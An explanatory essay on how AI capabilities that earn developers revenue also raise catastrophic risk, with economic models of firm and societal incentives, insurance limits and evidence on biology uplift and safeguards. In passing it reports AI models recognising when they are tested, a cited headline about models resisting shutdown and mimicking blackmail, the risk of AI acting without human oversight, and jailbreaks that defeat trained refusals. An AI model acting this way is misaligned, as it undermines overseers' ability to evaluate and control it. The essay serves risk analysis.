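# When the AI capabilities that earn revenue also create catastrophic risk

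## The argument that some AI revenue and some catastrophic risk have one source

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. These frontier developers, or labs, earn money from what the models can do, such as writing software, finding security flaws, answering expert questions in biology, or working through long assignments without supervision. Many of these capabilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Some also add to tail risk, which here means a small probability of very large harm: mass casualties, the crippling of critical systems, or the loss of human control over AI.

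Some writers on AI risk argue that for abilities of this kind profit and safety conflict directly. Their argument has four steps:

1. Customers pay a developer for an ability.
2. The same ability raises tail risk.
3. A developer that limits the ability in order to lower the risk therefore loses sales.
4. So a developer that seeks revenue has a standing reason to accept more risk.

The argument applies even to developers that want to avoid a catastrophe and take care to do so. It concludes that they face a pressure, which they can resist at a price in lost sales. That price depends mostly on separability, which is how much of a capability's danger a developer can remove without losing what customers pay for. If a developer could remove all of the danger this way, it would lose no sales and the argument would fail at its third step. Whether a developer resists the pressure also depends on how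 the lost sales compare with the part of the harm that would fall on the developer itself. A simple numerical model can make this comparison exact.

A developer can limit an ability in several ways, each of which loses customers for a different reason. It can run a classifier, a separate and smaller model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Classifiers sometimes block legitimate requests, and each of these false refusals gives a customer some reason to go elsewhere. The developer can offer vetted access, selling the restricted capability only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, but it then loses those who fail the check or never apply. It can require a person's approval before the model acts, which leaves the customer with some of the work they were paying to avoid. It can also withhold the model altogether.

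The four-step argument concerns safety measures that customers notice and dislike, but much safety work is different. Some of it helps sales. A firm that buys a coding assistant wants one that does not delete the wrong files, so work that reduces errors makes the product both safer and easier to sell. Other safety work matters little to customers. For example, Anthropic told prospective investors that its models may recognise when researchers are testing them, which limits what the tests can reveal, as Hindustan Times reported in *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info*. Research on that problem costs money, and Anthropic said it did not know how much it would earn from its safety spending. But few customers would notice whether the research took place, so the conflict is over budgets. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went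 to safety.

### The abilities, and how customers pay for them

Five abilities matter most. They appear here roughly in order of how hard it seems to sell the useful part of each without the dangerous part, though this order is a conjecture.

- Biology expertise: drug companies and research laboratories buy it to develop treatments, and a would-be terrorist could use it to make a biological weapon.
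- Cyber expertise: software makers and security teams buy it to find and repair flaws in their systems, and attackers could use it to break into the same systems.
- Long autonomous work: businesses buy AI agents, which are models that pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, and an unsupervised agent could do serious damage before anyone steps in.
- Coding: companies of every kind buy it to produce software faster, and a model that writes most of a company's code could introduce vulnerabilities that no person reads closely enough to catch.
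- AI research automation: developers mostly use it themselves, to build their next models, and those models could improve faster than people can check them.

The overlap between useful and dangerous capabilities is clearest in biology. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests new models, told CBS News in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* that the capabilities that let a model help make a biological weapon are usually the same ones that let it help make vaccines. The overlap may not be complete, since a vaccine researcher may not need everything that a weapon-maker needs. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts, found that multiple companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing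 biological weapons. It also reports that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyberattacks.

How a developer charges affects how much revenue it loses from a restriction. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or images that a model reads or writes, while individual users can instead pay a fixed monthly subscription, as Hindustan Times explained in *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). When customers pay by use, revenue grows with the amount of work they hand over. An agent that spends hours on a task reads and writes far more tokens than a chatbot that answers one question. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* said that customers are deploying more agents to complete more steps, that each task consumes more tokens, and that the extra spending flows to Anthropic. If a safeguard stops the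 agent halfway, the developer can't bill for the remaining steps. A subscription fee stays the same however much the subscriber uses the model, so a restriction reduces subscription revenue only when it leads people to cancel or not to sign up.

Developers have tried to guard against this pressure by publishing safety frameworks, which commit them to stronger safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, called a capability threshold. OpenAI's framework has thresholds named "High" and "Critical", and Anthropic's has CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025 and that most risk management of this kind remains voluntary.

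In May 2025, as Anthropic prepared to release Claude Opus 4, its tests suggested that the model was better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that the model was dangerous, so it released it under a stricter standard, reserved for models that might "substantially increase" the ability of people with basic scientific training to obtain or use such weapons. The standard added tighter security and systems to detect and refuse certain harmful requests, among other measures. While Anthropic was finalising these measures, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said, "We really don’t want to impact customers," as TIME reported in *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic reasoned that if a policy bars a developer from releasing a model until the safeguards are ready, the developer has a commercial incentive to build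 them on time. That works only while the developer keeps to the policy, and TIME pointed out that Anthropic judged its own compliance and could change the policy at will.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument predates the products: in 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that people could get most of the benefit of advanced AI from "tools". His example was Google Maps, which plans and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. An AI that only gave information could not take a harmful action, because a person would review each suggestion before carrying it out.

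The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that firms would not settle for tools. The economic part of the reply rests on Amdahl's law, under which the steps of a process that nobody speeds up limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If a human reviewer accounts for a share *h* of the total time, then making everything else instantaneous speeds up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. Gwern's example is a trading algorithm with a human overseer who causes half of the delay. However good the algorithm becomes, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now. As the algorithm gets faster, the overseer accounts for a growing share of the delay, so the firm gains more by removing the overseer. Doing so makes the product worth more but also removes the safeguard.

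Gwern also argued that confinement would make an AI worse at giving information, because a system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and when to consult the internet will answer better than one that cannot. Gwern conceded that regulation and fear of tail risks might slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". The essay makes a good case that the pressure favors agents, but a weak case for how strong it is. The economic part draws on trading, chess and drone warfare, and it doesn't estimate what a developer would lose by keeping the human in place.

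*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which cites Gwern's essay, made the case more cautiously. Carlsmith, writing at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, divided the argument for an AI catastrophe into six premises. One is that people will have strong incentives to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or hacking; make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He expects such systems mainly because they would be useful. Designing and selling a product, or running a scientific experiment, requires choosing actions by their likely results, with little room for trial and error. Leaving planning out of AI would lower the risk, he wrote, but would also "substantially curtail the ways in which AI can be useful". If sales depend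 on that usefulness, limiting a dangerous ability loses customers.

Carlsmith used "incentive" in a broad sense. Suppose people will pay for tables, and the cheapest way to make a table is out of flammable wood. Carpenters then have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay as much or more for fire-resistant ones. Similarly, the cheapest way to make what an AI customer wants may create danger, even if the customer wants nothing dangerous. Carlsmith thought, for instance, that training general planners might be the most efficient way to get models that can learn many different tasks.

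He also had doubts. In his view, claims that AI will need some capability for a task because humans use it for that task have a poor track record. He sketched how a company might automate a chief executive's long-term planning with several narrower systems. One would propose plans, another would predict their effect on earnings, and a third would predict whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical. The combined system would still plan, but people could do some of the steps and so keep a check on the rest. He wrote that he would find it substantially comforting if planning systems turned out not to be uniquely useful.

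Events have supported Gwern's claim about demand. Developers now sell agents because it makes business sense and users want them, as *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, explains. But the existence of this market does not show whether customers need their agents to have enough freedom to be dangerous.

### A developer's own account

Gwern and Carlsmith were describing other people's businesses. Anthropic, a frontier developer, set out both the commercial case and the danger of its own business in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026. The company amended the filing on 2 November, and its shares began trading on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has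 pared gains since* (2026).

Anthropic is pitching investors on more autonomous AI. Alongside its revenue growth, it presents a plan to move beyond conversational AI to systems that independently carry out complex, multi-step professional work in fields including software, finance and the life sciences, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the company defines agents as systems that complete multi-step tasks with limited supervision.

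Anthropic's risk factors present agents' ability to work with limited supervision as a hazard. They warn that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it, turn it into a weapon or let it operate with high autonomy, and acknowledge that this concern exists "within our organization", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company says that as systems come to act with less human oversight, they could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", as quoted by Mint in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Buyers pay for agents that can work with limited supervision, which is also a condition under which Anthropic expects the harm to grow. The company makes a similar pair of statements about using its models to build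 their successors. Anthropic described the risk from growth itself more bluntly in a September draft of the prospectus, writing that developing more advanced models and expanding their uses "could further increase the risk that our models cause harm", according to Hindustan Times.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes David Hsu, who studies technology and entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Hsu said Anthropic wants investors to pay for "a race to more autonomous AI" even though it admits that its models' abilities may grow faster than its ability to make them safe. He called this a governance issue rather than an ordinary technology risk.

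The filing's warnings are easy to overinterpret. Companies that go public commonly disclose many risks, as Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News, and a warning to investors doesn't include an estimate of how likely the harm is. Even so, Anthropic's list is long, at 93 pages, compared with 38 in the filing by the rocket and AI company SpaceX. Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger to sound like a normal business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

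The S-1 is weaker evidence about lost sales. In the September draft, Anthropic said that its revenue depends on launching new models and that it must keep releasing more advanced ones to stay competitive. That implies that holding back would cost it money in general, but does not show what it would lose by restricting any one ability. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose, which is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

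Critics of the argument make three main objections. The first is that the dangerous part of an ability is often small, so a developer can remove it and still sell nearly everything customers want. The second is that wide access also helps defenders, who can use the same abilities to repair software or develop vaccines, so restricting sales may leave the world less safe. The third is that caution attracts customers. Anthropic told investors that the market will reward reliable and trustworthy AI. In November 2025, CBS News observed in *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning* that building a brand around safety did not seem to have hurt the company's bottom line.

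## When a developer gains from selling a capability that society would restrict

Suppose a firm can sell a capability that slightly raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Five quantities determine whether the sale is worthwhile, both for the firm and for society as a whole:

- *R* is the firm's yearly profit from the capability.
- *S* is the yearly benefit to buyers beyond the price they pay.
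- *p* is the chance of a catastrophe that the capability adds each year.
- *H* is the total harm a catastrophe would do.
- *V* is the most the firm can lose, which is its own value.

A firm that cares only about money sells if its profit, *R*, exceeds its expected loss, *pV*. Society gains from the sale if *R* + *S* > *pH*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that *R* is $10 billion, *S* is $5 billion, *V* is $1.5 trillion, *H* is $20 trillion and *p* is 0.1%. The values of *V* and *H* are realistic in size. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the price of its share offering, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) notes that US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety policy. At that value, $20 trillion corresponds to two million deaths.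 For comparison, Covid-19 killed 1.3 million people in the United States.

With these figures, the firm expects to lose 0.1% of $1.5 trillion, or $1.5 billion a year. It earns $10 billion, so it sells. Society expects to lose 0.1% of $20 trillion, or $20 billion, and gain $15 billion in benefits, so it would be better off without the sale.

The firm breaks even when the added risk *p* is *R*/*V*, or 0.67%, and society breaks even when *p* is (*R* + *S*)/*H*, or 0.075%. Below 0.075%, both gain from the sale. Between 0.075% and 0.67%, the firm gains but society loses. Above 0.67%, the firm also expects to lose from the sale, so its own interest is enough to keep the capability off the market.

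The firm's break-even point also depends on how its value compares with its profit. A firm worth 150 times its yearly profit from a capability will accept a yearly risk of up to 1 in 150. If its value collapsed to $100 billion while the capability still earned $10 billion a year, it would accept a risk of up to 10%, so a firm in financial trouble has less reason to be careful.

### Adding a restriction

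Now suppose the firm can also sell the capability with a restriction that removes 80% of the risk but some of the benefits to itself and its buyers. A classifier that rarely blocks a legitimate request might reduce those benefits by 5%, while requiring a person to approve each step of an agent's work might reduce them by 60%.

| Yearly amounts (invented figures) | Restriction costs 5% of benefits | Restriction costs 60% of benefits |
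|---|---|---|
| Profit the firm gives up | $0.5bn | $6bn |
| Expected loss the firm avoids | $1.2bn | $1.2bn |
| Benefits society gives up | $0.75bn | $9bn |
| Expected harm society avoids | $16bn | $16bn |
| Does the firm adopt it unprompted? | Yes | No |

The firm adopts the cheap restriction without a law or campaign because it saves money, but refuses the expensive one, even though society would gain $7 billion a year from it. The risk and the harm are the same in both columns, which differ only in separability.

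At this level of risk, the firm will accept any restriction that removes less than 12% of the benefits, since 12% of its profit is $1.2 billion. Society's limit is much higher, at about 73%. The restricted product still causes $4 billion of expected harm, so it is better than no product as long as more than $4 billion of benefits remain. Beyond that limit, society would do best if the firm didn't sell the capability at all.

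These limits change with *p*. If the firm believed the yearly risk was above 0.5%, it would adopt even the restriction that costs 60%. A developer's willingness to restrict a product therefore depends on its own estimate of the danger as well as on separability.

### Why the firm's concern stops at its own value

The firm in the example ignores most of the harm because it would never have to pay for it. A catastrophe would do $20 trillion of damage, but the firm could pay at most $1.5 trillion before going bankrupt. Limited liability protects its shareholders' other property, so everyone else would bear the remaining $18.5 trillion.

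Economists call a party "judgment-proof" if it has too little money to pay for the harm it might do. Shavell (2005) analyzes the problem for individuals and argues that many of the conclusions should carry over to firms. People who must pay for all the harm they cause will take up a risky activity only if its benefits exceed the expected harm, and will then take the right amount of care. People whose assets are smaller than the potential harm take up the activity too often and have too little reason to take care, as when the firm refuses the expensive restriction.

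The gap grows with the size of the catastrophe. Suppose the worst outcome killed everyone in the United States, about 340 million people. At $10 million per death, *H* would be $3,400 trillion, and society's break-even risk would fall to about 0.0004% a year. The firm's break-even risk would stay at 0.67%, because the firm can't lose more than everything it has.

Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the prospect of a government bailout also limits a firm's losses, just as a shortage of assets does. If the firm expected a rescue to preserve half its value, its break-even risk would double to 1.33%.

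Insurance could in principle make the firm pay for the expected harm that its accounts leave out. A fair yearly premium for $20 trillion of cover would be $20 billion, which is twice the profit from the capability, so a firm that had to pay it would stop selling. But a firm has little reason to buy cover for harm that it would never pay for, and even if insurance were compulsory, it would need an insurer that could bear the loss. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The company adds that it may be unable to get cover for some AI-related liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

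The little that is known about actual policies fits that warning. In 2025 Semafor relayed a report that OpenAI had perhaps $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though sources disputed the figure. That is 0.0015% of the harm in the example. EconoFact explains that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents to predict losses with. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers seemed ready to exclude some or all uses of AI when business policies came up for renewal. The market may still grow. National Law Review compares it to insurance against cyberattacks, a risk that insurers first excluded from ordinary policies and later covered separately. But cyber policies mostly cover losses frequent enough for insurers to learn from.

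### How much risk society should accept

In the one-firm model, society chooses by adding up gains and losses in dollars. This is too simple for a technology that might make everyone far richer or kill them all, because an extra dollar matters less to people the richer they are. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, addressed this problem in an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023).

In Jones's simplest model, society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Jones compares the two using the value of a year of life, which in the United States is about $250,000, or six times an average person's yearly consumption of about $40,000. A 1% chance of losing something worth six times consumption costs 6% of consumption. The gain is 10%, so society should start. But a year of life becomes more valuable relative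 to consumption as people get richer, and society should stop when it is worth ten times consumption, since the cost then equals the gain.

How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

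The answer also depends heavily on the level of risk. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, the cost of the first year is 12% of consumption, and society should never switch the AI on, even when γ is 1. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up".

He then built a second model, in which society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. The table gives the largest risk worth taking. In the last column, the AI also cures diseases and cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%.

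| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly raises the extinction risk that society would accept, but longer lives raise it a great deal. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. People who already have plenty gain little from more consumption, but they still gain from living longer. Caring more about future generations strengthens this effect, because future generations would also live longer. Without the medical gains, the same concern makes society more cautious.

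In the one-firm model, *S* should include the value of any lives that the capability saves. At $10 million each, 500 lives a year are worth $5 billion, which would raise the total benefit in the example from $15 billion to $20 billion, where society breaks even. If the capability saved more than 500 lives a year, the conflict would disappear even without a restriction.

Jones's results describe what a planner who counts everyone's gains and losses should choose, so they do not mean that a company should take a 29% risk of extinction if it expects to cure enough diseases. A firm that can lose only *V* does not choose the way that planner does. Jones also left out the options of spending money on safety or waiting until the risk is lower. His planner considers the certain death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance that everyone dies equally bad, whereas many people think the second is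 worse. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses the same kind of utility function, cautions that one number has to describe both how people spread their own consumption over time and how willing humanity is to risk extinction, and that there is little reason to think it can describe both.

In the 2025 paper, Jones assumed that developers will build advanced AI anyway, and asked how much to spend on making it safer. In most of the cases he tried, it was worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year over the next decade, even if people cared only about those already alive. For the United States, that is roughly $290 billion a year. The main exceptions were cases where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. By that standard, a restriction that costs society $9 billion a year is cheap if it works.

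### Where the one-firm model may mislead

The biggest weakness of the model is that nobody knows *p*, the risk that one capability adds in one year. Bengio and colleagues write that evidence about AI's risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess. Surveys do not help much. Jones reports that when researchers asked over 2,500 AI scientists about existential risk, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. But those answers are guesses about AI as a whole, not about the yearly risk from a single capability.

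Experience would settle the matter only slowly. If the true risk were 0.67% a year, the firm would have a 93% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for a decade. At 0.075%, the chance would be 99%. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore almost equally likely at both ends of the range in which firm and society disagree. A firm could sincerely put the risk at 0.02% and conclude that society gains from its product, while a regulator who put it at 0.2% would conclude the opposite. The firm profits from believing the lower number, and Trout lists overconfidence among the biases to expect in a young industry with many venture-backed startups.

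Founders may also care about more than profit. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing models and not to give in to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders have the power to keep that promise because they jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, as Mowshowitz explains. In the example, they would adopt the restriction that removes 60% of the benefits even if they valued each dollar of gain or harm to other people at only about 41 cents.

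It is hard to tell whether any real founders care that much. Mowshowitz thinks that the S-1 plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he takes it to mean that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Amodei and his six co-founders owned about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They therefore have a lot to gain from sales, but their wealth may not make them reckless. In Jones's first model, richer people are less willing to gamble with their lives because more money would improve their lives so little.

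A firm can lose sales long before any catastrophe. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* reports that Anthropic told investors it could lose customers and revenue if its models were used harmfully. Suppose the firm in the example also faces a 10% yearly chance of a lesser incident that would wipe out 5% of its value, or $75 billion. That adds $7.5 billion to its expected yearly loss. If the expensive restriction also prevents 80% of these incidents, it now reduces the firm's expected yearly loss by a total of $7.2 billion. This is more than the $6 billion of profit the firm would give up, so the firm adopts the restriction.

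So ordinary commercial caution could produce much of the restraint society wants, provided that the same restriction prevents both small incidents and catastrophes, which it may not. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that market forces discipline firms fairly well over small risks and product accidents, but too weakly over catastrophes that harm outsiders. Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation for all of them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. A firm that considers only its own losses will ignore this harm to its rivals. Rivals also complicate the model because they might sell the capability if the firm does not.

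Finally, a capability may lower other risks, as when defenders use it to repair software. In the example, society breaks even if a capability that adds 0.1 percentage points of risk also removes 0.025 points elsewhere. Jones mentions a more general version of this idea from Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that faster growth might get humanity sooner through a dangerous period when it is too poor to spend enough on safety.

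A restriction can also do harm by keeping the capability from people who would use it for protection. Suppose the restriction that removes 60% of the benefits also removes 60% of the protection. If the unrestricted capability prevents more than about 0.06 percentage points of other risk a year, the restriction makes society worse off.

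## Biology expertise: blocking dangerous topics while selling to scientists

Vaccine developers and weapon-makers need some of the same knowledge, but most biologists who pay for AI don't work on dangerous viruses. An AI company may therefore be able to block a few topics and still sell biologists help with the rest, which is why biology comes first in the conjectured order of separability.

### What scientists buy

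Researchers use two kinds of AI. General-purpose models such as Claude search scientific papers and combine their findings, plan experiments, write analysis code and suggest why an experiment failed. Specialised biological models, trained on protein or DNA sequences, predict what a protein does or design a new one. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how the two increasingly work together. One system built on a general-purpose model helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful gene editing. Claude has designed new proteins that bind to chosen targets, as many drugs do, and laboratory tests confirmed the designs. An OpenAI model wrote scripts that directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly.

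Anthropic sells its most capable model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is open to everyone but has strict biology safeguards. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model with looser safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for it through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). The standard price is $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed up to £200 million to a new British AI Biosecurity Lab, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported. The lab is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

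Neither company seems to have published what it earns from life-science customers. Outsiders therefore cannot put a figure on the profit at stake.

### How the same knowledge could help make a weapon

A model that predicts which mutations let a virus escape immunity helps a vaccine developer prepare for the next variant, but it could also help someone trying to defeat a vaccine. Chan and colleagues give an example from chemistry, in which researchers took a drug-discovery model designed to avoid toxic molecules and changed it to look for them instead. Within hours, it had listed tens of thousands of possible poisons. Such a list is still far from a weapon, since someone would have to make the substance and find a way to use it.

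AI could add to the danger by helping novices do what trained people can already do, or by helping experts do something new. Anthropic has a threshold for each. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 placed it at CB-1 but below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion, partly because Opus 5.5 shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

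OpenAI's "High" level roughly matches CB-1, since it covers models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, while Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its own critical threshold.

Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.2 is also below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model on demanding scientific scenarios, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the virus scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model highly capable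 at literature review and computational analysis, but poor at identifying which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

A drug company would pay for a model that saves days of work, and it would pay more for one with better judgement. But better judgement would also bring the model closer to CB-2. Blocking topics can't entirely remove this overlap, because a good research scientist's skill applies across topics.

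Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have crossed that threshold. Anthropic also sets the threshold itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among its policy changes.

### Evidence that models help novices

Models do very well on written tests of biology. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. This result did not show whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work.

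*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this question so far. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers off. Participants worked without instruction in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

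Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models may still have helped with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and the model group got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a large improvement.

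The trial was also too small, given how few participants succeeded. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. At the lower rate they observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. The trial also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

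The result is even weaker evidence about later models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen the right DNA pieces for the assembly task. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that poor lab skills were the main obstacle. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41%, about twice the rate implied by the original count.

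Choosing the pieces is a purely computational step, and the mid-2025 models often gave bad advice on it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A new trial would therefore probably find a larger effect, though people with bad plans might have failed at the bench even with good ones. No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

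Access to language models already has a large effect on how well novices do biology tasks on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues found that it raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a test of long written answers about virology, on which novices with and without access scored about the same.

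Biologists disagree about how much protection the remaining gap gives, since it depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by doing laboratory work rather than reading about it. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. They and Rodriguez work at or with SecureBio, which exists to reduce biological risks. However, a fair number of scientists think existing controls are sufficient, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026).

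Even a well-measured uplift would not translate directly into *p*, the yearly chance of catastrophe that a capability adds. Forecasters surveyed for Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. Their guess covers outbreaks of any size, most of which would presumably fall far short of a catastrophe, and it assumes a far larger uplift than Hong and colleagues found.

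### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text about dangerous biology from the training data and training models from scratch. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The models had much less knowledge of biological threats and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge, even after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so giving a filtered model a search tool would make it less safe.

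The developers of Evo 2, a biological model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data, and the model then did poorly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) treats this as early evidence that pathogen data matters for dangerous abilities. But Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later trained Evo 2 on data from 110 harmful human viruses and recovered a modest ability to identify variants of the Covid-19 virus that evade immunity. Anyone who can download a model and obtain the missing data can attempt the same. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose controlling the data itself. Their scheme has five tiers, and the lowest, which covers the vast majority of biological data, would carry no restrictions.

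Unlike other safeguards, filtering removes the knowledge for every customer, including a vaccine laboratory that has passed every check. A developer that filtered broadly could not sell those laboratories a model like Mythos without training a second model. Filtering therefore makes most commercial sense for knowledge that almost no customer needs.

### Training refusals and adding classifiers

The other methods leave the knowledge in the model and are meant to control who gets it. A developer can train the model to decline dangerous requests, which adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer. But users sometimes find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get past a trained refusal, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can train the refusals away.

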